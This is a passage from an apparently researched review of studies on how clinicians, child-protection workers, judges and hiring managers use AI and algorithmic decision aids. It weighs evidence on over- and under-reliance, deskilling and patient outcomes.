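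Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have stopped examining the samples closely and been slow to resume, or they may have learned from the AI where to draw the line between the two diagnoses. Results on samples split exactly 50 to 50, on which the AI had never advised, give the second explanation some support. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it.

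The paper describes this as an influence "in the long term", but the second phase came straight after the first, and nobody tested whether the errors lasted until the next day. The volunteers had also learned the rule only minutes earlier, whereas clinicians would bring years of training to a real sample.

### Whether use weakens the skill to catch errors

A professional could also lose skills she already had, which would make a bad aid harder to detect. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the results a doctor sees are sure to point toward the truth about the machine only while she acts on her own judgement. If she follows the machine, they may mislead her.

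*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) explains how an accurate aid might have this effect. It holds that people learn from an aid by checking its answers, and that a genuine check teaches them the same amount whatever prompted it. People sensibly check less when an aid has always been right, so they may learn less from it than from an aid they know to be fallible, even if the accurate aid follows every answer with a correct explanation. The theory is about how much people learn, and it doesn't establish that experienced professionals forget what they know.

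The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A Polish study, which Sánchez reviews, examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the procedures done before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of those done afterwards.

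The Hungarian news site Life.hu reports 1,443 colonoscopies. If about half took place in each period, chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have had less time for each procedure. A before-and-after comparison can't separate such changes from the effect of the AI. That would require a comparison group of similar doctors who worked during the same months and never used the AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a sign that more research is needed.

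Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have gotten used to waiting for the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. In that case a reminder might restore their performance, while lost skill would require retraining.

A Norwegian study did not find the same decline. According to Life.hu, it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. The study is apparently a trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which included doctors with different levels of experience. The result weakens the case that AI generally erodes skill, but does not refute it. With only 13 doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest decline, and some doctors may have got worse while others improved.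 The large number of colonoscopies doesn't solve this problem, because procedures by so few doctors reveal little about how others would respond.

Training with an aid may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. This is plausible, since a mark on a growth that a trainee has overlooked shows her what to look for next time. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

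## What decision aids change in clinical practice

A decision aid's correct answer improves a patient's health only if a clinician accepts it and changes the treatment because of it, and the new treatment works better than the old one would have. For example, if an AI helps a doctor find one more growth in the bowel, the patient benefits only if the doctor removes the growth and it would otherwise have caused harm. Most studies of decision aids stop before measuring whether patients benefit.

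The next table follows 1,000 invented patients through these steps.

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| The clinician alone would misdiagnose them | 100 |
| The aid gives the right diagnosis | 70 |
| The clinician accepts it | 35 |
| The new diagnosis changes the treatment | 20 |
| The new treatment changes the outcome | 5 |

The last two numbers are small because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, and many patients recover regardless of treatment. The aid would therefore appear to help 35 patients in a study of diagnoses but only 5 in a study of outcomes. Poor reliance explains only part of the loss. If the clinician accepted all 70 correct diagnoses and the same share of them changed the patient's outcome, the aid would still help only 10 patients. She may also follow wrong advice about patients she would have diagnosed correctly, which would reduce the gain further.

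An aid can also lose accuracy before any clinician acts on its advice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. The AI detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist who read them. But when the researchers ran it on new patients at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold for flagging an image.

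Few studies of decision aids measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them about diagnosis. Of the 26 about treatment decisions, only four judged the AI by patient outcomes. About 86 per cent of all the studies reported positive results, but these included faster work and users' acceptance, so the reviewers warn against reading that figure as an estimate of clinical benefit.

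### Physicians with access to GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment with 50 American physicians. Half had access to GPT-4, and the other half had only conventional resources, such as Google and an online medical reference. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

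The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial found no clear benefit, but it can't rule out a gain of several points.

The researchers themselves also gave each case to GPT-4 three times. Its median score was 92 per cent, and they estimated that it scored 16 points higher (2 to 30) than the physicians who worked without it.

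The trial does not establish whether the physicians rejected good answers from GPT-4 or never received them, because its outcome measures were scores and time. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived did consult GPT-4. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and always included the case and the questions, so a physician who typed in a few symptoms may have got a worse answer. Of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, 16 had never used language models or had used them less than once a month.

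The scoring may also have favoured the model. A physician who left out a piece of evidence lost points even if her diagnosis was right, and she had about ten minutes per case. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer systems also outscore physicians in tests without real patients. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, cites a 2026 study in which an autonomous system called MIRA worked on 311 cases with simulated health records. Its diagnoses were right in 87.8 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent for physicians. A stronger model could help physicians more, but such a test does not measure how much their diagnoses would improve if they used it.

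### Physicians trained to use a language model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial in Pakistan with a very different result. All the physicians first received training in AI, including language models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without a language model.

| | Goh and colleagues | Trial in Pakistan |
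|---|---|---|
| When it ran | Late 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Physicians | 50 | 58 (of 60 who started) |
| Time for up to six written cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Model alone | 16 points above physicians without it | 11.5 points above physicians with it |

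The paper presents its result as evidence that physicians need training in AI. Training may well have helped, but both groups had it, so the trial did not test its effect. To test it, the researchers would also have needed untrained physicians, some with the model and some without.

The physicians in Pakistan also scored much lower without the model than the Americans did, so they had more to gain from it. They seem to have made better use of it too. Adding the two differences in the last column puts the model 39 points above the unaided physicians in Pakistan, and those who used it gained 27.5 of these points, or about 70 per cent. The Americans gained 2 of 16 points, or about 12 per cent, though the upper end of the interval would allow half. Training could explain why the physicians in Pakistan made better use of the model. So could their lower scores without it, because a physician with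 no firm answer of her own has less reason to reject the model's.

Relying more on a model's advice also leads to worse decisions when the advice is wrong. In an experiment by Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored 14 points lower when the researchers put errors into some of the recommendations.

Both trials used written cases, in which someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Neither result shows what physicians would do with a patient who leaves out a symptom, or whether a better score would lead to better treatment.

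### Teams that beat the clinician but not the AI

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Gupta's article in the Hindustan Times describes an unnamed analysis of 52 studies that appears to be this one. He reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but he gives no margin of error. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Strong and colleagues likewise report that Liu's team found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams seldom outperform both members.

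These two findings are compatible. The endoscopists in the Barrett's trial gained 5.8 points from using the AI but still finished 10.6 points below it. A hospital that must leave every decision to a clinician would welcome such a gain. If it could let the AI decide some cases alone, it would also have to consider what it loses by leaving them to clinicians.

Many studies can't answer that second question. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in Strong's review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The seven-point average is also hard to apply to any particular aid because it combines different tasks and systems. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that the results in Liu's synthesis also depended on how the clinician and the AI shared the work.

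### How radiologists responded to mammography alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through Germany's screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests.

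Radiologists in the study could choose, for each examination, whether to use software that tagged some as normal and others as highly suspicious. The software did not display the highly suspicious tag at first. If a radiologist judged such an examination to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The study therefore recorded radiologists' judgements before the alert, the software's advice and their responses to it, all in ordinary practice.

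| Stage (260,739 women screened with AI) | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist judged them clear and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| She accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was among those recalled | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, or 52 per cent of those they saw. Nobody can tell from these figures how many rejections were mistakes, because a woman whose radiologists all see nothing suspicious does not have the tests that would reveal a cancer. The accepted alerts were clearly useful, and led to one cancer diagnosis for every 2.7 recalls.

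Overriding the software in the other direction yielded much less. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a conference although the software had tagged them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). The 204 cancers found after an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0, though the second radiologist might have found some of them without the alert.

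The study was not randomized, and adjusting for differences between the groups reversed the result for recalls. Before the adjustment, radiologists recalled more women with AI than without (44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000). Afterwards, they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 and 38.3). The adjustment is reasonable, because radiologists used the software more for some kinds of examination than others. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias with a placebo comparison, in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8 per cent. But the interval around that figure (−9.9 to 11.6) is wide enough to include a bias two-thirds as large as the reported gain. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

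Finding more cancers does not necessarily reduce the number of women harmed by cancer. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be chance (−0.2 to 1.0). Researchers would have to follow the women for years to find out whether the software prevented advanced disease or deaths.

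### Better diagnoses without clearly fewer treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial in Kenya that followed patients after they left the clinic. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, treat patients there without a senior colleague in the room. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes as the officer enters them. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer can ignore. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first to test how generative AI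 affects patients' outcomes.

An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), had raised hopes by finding that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Penda actively encouraged officers to use the tool in that study, while the later trial added no incentives.

Family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits from the trial. Officers with the AI had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and their treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

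The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). But after adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

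The two comparisons can give opposite results because the groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without AI, while another contributed 90 and 585. Suppose the AI cuts failures by a fifth everywhere, from 1 to 0.8 per cent at an easy clinic and from 4 to 3.2 per cent at a hard one. If 70 per cent of the AI group attend the hard clinic and 70 per cent of the other group attend the easy one, the overall failure rates will be 2.5 per cent with the AI and 1.9 per cent without it.

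The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it could still be due to chance. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. Reliably detecting a fall from 20 to 15 would take about 32,000 patients, by the usual formula and with their allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer, but the trial had fewer than 10,000. The result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

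Records of particular conditions suggest that patients lose some of the benefit of a better diagnosis because officers often do not act on it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 132 patients in the AI group, but only 23 of them started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 in the other group. Officers tested only about 5 per cent of the patients they identified as at risk of diabetes, with or without the AI. Some of these patients may rightly have waited for another visit. Officers also prescribed antibiotics to similar proportions of patients with fever in both groups (76 per cent with the AI and 79 per cent without).

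Sometimes a decision aid's prompt does lead to a diagnosis and treatment. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the referral, the child might have seemed well for two weeks, and the trial would probably not have counted his case as a failure. Because of its 14-day limit, the trial may have missed some of the most valuable corrections.

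### Whether rejected advice explains the missing benefit

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* states that clinicians reject advice that conflicts with their first judgement, and that patients' outcomes therefore do not change. The Kenyan trial offers a partial check of this claim, because its expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the AI issued when it classified something in an officer's notes as wrong or harmful.

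The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they usually accepted at least part of the advice that contradicted them. But the experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these were among the 805 cases in which the officer did not fully follow the advice.

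That is direct evidence of under-reliance, with some reservations. An officer may have known that a patient could not pay for a test, or may have followed the part of the advice that mattered. The review also covered only red alerts, so it did not capture any problems that officers missed because the signal was green. Agweyu and colleagues did not report whether patients fared worse when officers departed from good advice, so it is only an inference that under-reliance may have deprived patients of some benefit.

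In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 studies measured clinicians' trust in AI. Of these, 41 asked clinicians about their trust, 17 observed their behavior, and 6 compared their trust with the AI's accuracy. Some used more than one method. So when an accurate aid brings little benefit, researchers who attribute this to distrust are often guessing.

### Time

None of these studies shows that an aid saved clinicians much time. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each written case, but the interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. In Pakistan the estimate was 6 seconds less, with an interval from 68 seconds less to 55 seconds more. The median consultation in Kenya lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the full range of times suggests that consultations with the AI were very slightly longer.

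The German radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one it had not classified, and 99 seconds on one it found highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only when radiologists used the software, so they could not compare them with reading times without it. Normal images are probably quicker to read even without the software.

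## What decision aids change in child protection, courts and hiring

Child-protection workers, judges and hiring managers often can't check their decisions because what they decide affects which outcomes they see, just as a doctor who skips a biopsy doesn't learn whether the patient had cancer. To find out whether a score improves these decisions, researchers need random assignment or outcomes recorded outside the agency, and ideally both.

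### A trial of risk scores in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a child-protection agency in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see risk scores for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The study followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

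The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The score drew mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and left out the new allegation. Teams heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score and talked until they all agreed. They were free to ignore the score but wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

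Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 | 0.11 |
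| Injury | 166 | −34 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 137 | −16 | 0.34 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 12 | −2 | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but chance could explain any one of these falls, including the 21 per cent drop in injuries highlighted in the abstract. Grimon and Mills also combined the six into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, and the result depends somewhat on that choice. When they counted each visit once, even if it belonged to several of the six kinds, the fall was 13 per cent (p = 0.10).

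The difference was clearest among the children who suffered most. Without the score, 1.5 per cent of children were in the worst-affected 1 per cent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6 per cent with it (p = 0.004). Nobody had planned this comparison in advance either. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have avoided hospitals. The trial found no clear effect on foster-care placements or repeat reports, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

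### The same number of investigations, but of different children

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not they had the score, and in both groups the rate was much the same for high-scoring and low-scoring children. More investigations of high-scoring children therefore do not explain the result. An earlier draft of the paper reported a slight shift of investigations away from high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills now attribute this shift to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, where staff did not consult the tool, and have removed these children from the analysis.

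A team can have good reasons not to follow such a score. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, and rules one out if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families also had an open case already, and the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year. Another visit might have added little, and the score would not show this because it predicts risk, not how much a visit would help.

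But if teams did not follow the score, it is harder to see how it could have protected children. It may have helped them choose better among children with the same score. Suppose 100 children have the same score and 20 of them are in danger. A team investigates 30 of the 100 whether or not it sees the score, but finds 8 of the endangered children without it and 14 with it. The investigation rate is 30 per cent either way, but seeing the score leaves six fewer children in danger.

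The trial's results fit this pattern. Among uninvestigated children who scored 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score and only 0.1 above when they had (p = 0.07). Across all scores, uninvestigated children came to slightly less harm when the team had seen the score. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, so unless this difference is itself due to chance, the teams that saw the score must have chosen safer children to leave uninvestigated. Investigators, who normally did not know the score, found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group whose teams saw it and 6 per cent in the other group.

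Better selection could explain the whole benefit only if investigations prevented a lot of harm. The uninvestigated children, 70 per cent of the sample, were 0.06 standard deviations safer when teams had the score. The investigated 30 per cent would therefore have started out about 0.14 standard deviations more endangered than the children teams investigated without it. Yet the overall result implies that they ended up about 0.03 better off. Investigation would then have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than it did in the other group. This is possible, since the children whom the agency placed in foster care differed from the others by 0.46, but all of these estimates are rough.

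The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's past (by 4.3 points). The reduction in harm was almost entirely among complicated reports, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a long history, so they could think about what had changed in the family. But they can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the history.

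Investigations did change a lot for one group, Black children with below-median scores. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with below-median scores. With the score, the gap almost vanished. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and the version of this analysis that Grimon and Mills registered in advance gave a smaller and much less certain effect.

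### Would following the score have been better?

State law prohibited a trial group in which the score alone decided which children to investigate. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result by assuming that the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores.

When this rule would have led to the same decision the workers made, the outcome is known. When workers investigated a child whom the rule would have left out, nobody knows what would have happened without the visit. Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off, which favours the rule. For children whom the rule would have selected but the workers left out, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

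Even with this head start, the rule did slightly worse than workers who had the score, under any realistic assumption about how much a visit helps. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation has less support on children's health than the abstract implies. The claim has more support on fairness, because the rule would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made on their own, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

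Grimon and Mills also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation of every child above some high score. Without the tool, such a rule might have caught many endangered children whom workers missed. Once workers could see the score, the high-scoring children they didn't select for investigation were hardly worse off than average, so the rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

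### Caseworkers who explained the score away

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score. Transcripts can show how a team reacts to a score it did not expect, which hospital records can't.

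The transcripts and the hospital records come from different counties and trials, so the two studies share no data. However, the same research centre in New Zealand helped develop both studies' tools, and both tools use a 20-point score to predict placement in foster care within two years.

Caseworkers in Douglas County paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children placed in foster care at each score, which would have given a 12 a definite meaning, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

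Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the caseworkers' decision. When a score disagreed, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it put too much weight on old events or on single factors such as a parent's drinking, or that it missed the context. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

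Some of these reasons were sound. The tool did not use the new allegation, so its score could not reflect a recent divorce or a fresh injury. For the same reason, a family with no history will tend to score low even if the new allegation is serious, so caseworkers should have been as wary of low scores that supported closing a case as they were of high scores. Several caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

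A high score changed a decision only twice. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse because important details were missing. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to combine a new allegation of sexual abuse with an open investigation.

The order of the discussion may explain why these teams changed so little. In Douglas County, caseworkers looked at the score only after they had made an initial decision, so they had a position to defend. In the hospital-records trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. The comparison is only suggestive, because the counties also differed in other ways and the Douglas County recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced.

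Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and final decisions, which they take to confirm that scores rarely changed minds. This is weak evidence by itself, since Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in a county where the score may have prevented harm. The transcripts are more convincing because they record what each team thought before and after it saw the score.

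### Staff who followed the score more closely

Elsewhere, access to a score did change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but treated lower-risk children much as before. The county later received fewer new reports of maltreatment about children in the group with the score.

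Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but foster placements alone could also reduce reports, because a child in care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour would have reported. Grimon and Mills found that repeat reports and hospital records did not always lead to the same conclusion, which is a reason to measure both. Supervisors may also have had more freedom to follow a score than the Colorado teams did, because the supervisors were deciding how closely to look at a case, while the law often determined whether the Colorado teams investigated.

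A wrong score can do harm if staff follow it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the tool to display some mistaken scores. Screeners followed mistaken scores less often than correct ones, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval, as it did for the highest scores.

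The screeners would have agreed more often with correct scores than with mistaken ones even if they had never looked at the scores, so this pattern does not show that they could tell when a score was wrong. A screener who ignores the score and makes the right yes-or-no decision 70 per cent of the time will agree with 70 per cent of correct recommendations and 30 per cent of mistaken ones. But the screeners' decisions did change after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it altogether. They could also look up the family records behind the score, which gave them an independent way to notice that it did not fit. Either way, their discretion protected some families from the fault, which a rule making every score binding would not have done.

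That protection may depend on how experienced the worker is. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared hotline workers with different levels of experience. Senior workers were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other case features were the same. Less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done this work before the tool existed.

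It is unclear from the comparison which group decided better. Newer workers may have followed the score because they had nothing else to guide them, or they may have learned to weigh a family's history the way the tool does. Senior workers may have had better judgement, or just a lower threshold for investigating. Whichever group decided better, Cheng and Chouldechova worry that the high staff turnover in child welfare could soon leave an agency with few people who have ever judged a report without a score.

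### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. The judge received the scores and a recommendation in some cases and decided without them in others. She could release the person on a signed promise to return to court or require cash bail.

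When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released, so no one can tell whether jail was necessary. A detained defendant who would have returned to court and committed no crime has the same record as one who would have reoffended. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two groups of 1,000, and the judge jails 300 in each.

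| What happened, or would have happened | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 620 |
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 80 |
| Jailed, but would have stayed out of trouble | Unknown | 20 fewer than with the judge alone |
| Jailed, and would have reoffended | Unknown | 20 more than with the judge alone |

Because the defendants were assigned to groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 20 more of these people when she has the score, she jails about 20 fewer of them. Researchers can therefore tell whether the score improved her decisions without knowing how many people she jailed needlessly.

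Researchers have more difficulty evaluating the score alone. Suppose it would have released 50 people whom the judge jailed in both groups. Anywhere from none to all 50 might have reoffended if released, and no record can narrow this down. Researchers can only calculate the best and worst results the score could have had and compare both with the judge's. In Dane County, some people paid bail and went home, but researchers also can't know what they would have done if released on a signed promise alone.

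Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found from the trial's preliminary data that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behaviour. The scores may have made her more lenient toward women, and stricter toward men who scored high. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, then compared the judge alone, the judge with the scores and the scores alone. The scores did not make her decisions more accurate. Following the scores alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without them, and would have imposed needless bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones.

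Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. She may have been unusually good, or unusually set in her ways. The scores may also have added little because a person's age and criminal record are easy to take in. The Colorado score also summarised records that workers could look up, but those could include years of reports about several children and adults, and the score helped mostly in complicated cases.

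Other judges seem to do much worse when they overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. For about 90 per cent of the judges, overrides were less accurate than the algorithm's recommendations, and most of these judges did no better than random overrides would have. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. An average across all judges would have hidden this minority, and a study of a single judge can't show which group she belongs to.

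### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers also see only some outcomes, because they can observe the work only of people they hire. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whom they liked. Turnover in these jobs was high, so the researchers judged a hire by how long the person stayed. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before.

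Managers sometimes hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Hoffman and colleagues examined whether they had good reasons by comparing managers who had similar applicants but overruled the test at different rates. Suppose two managers each choose ten people from 20 green and 20 yellow applicants. The first hires ten greens, and the second hires seven greens and three yellows who impressed her at interview. If she learned something useful in the interviews that the test had missed, her ten workers should stay at least as long as the first manager's.

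Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who more often overruled a hiring test ended up with workers who left sooner. They also found that applicants with the test's top rating, green, whom managers had passed over but hired later, tended to stay longer than the yellow-rated applicants hired ahead of them.

A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for better work, but the researchers found no evidence that workers hired against the test were more productive. A more serious doubt is that managers who often overrule the test may differ in other ways, such as being harder to work for, which could also shorten stays. The comparison with applicants rated green who were hired later makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The result is also an average, so some of the overrides were probably right.

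### When discretion adds information

The professionals in these studies all had information that the aid lacked. Social workers heard the new allegation, judges saw the defendant, and managers met the applicants. Their discretion was valuable only when this extra information was relevant to the outcome and they gave it about the right weight.

The Colorado teams were well placed to do this because they knew that the score left out the allegation and that they had to take it into account. An interview is less clearly separate from a hiring test, because both are used to judge how an applicant will do in the job. A manager who likes an applicant can't easily tell whether she has noticed something the test missed or just enjoyed the conversation. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the few judges whose overrides beat the algorithm made more use of relevant information it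 lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Discretion can also lower accuracy for reasons other than poor judgement. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia were lenient toward young offenders even though they are especially likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated young offenders as less blameworthy. An analysis that counts only reoffending will classify this leniency as a mistake, even if the judge assessed the risk correctly.

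The Colorado and Dane County trials tested whether people decide better with a score than without one, while the research on hiring and bail judges tested whether people who have a recommendation should overrule it less. A score can improve decisions on average even if most overrides are mistakes, as apparently happened with the hiring test. So if an agency copied the Colorado tool and saw fewer injured children, it could not conclude that its workers were right each time they set aside a high score. To find out, it would have to follow the high-scoring children the workers did not investigate, as Grimon and Mills did.

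## Which changes to design, workflow and rules improve reliance

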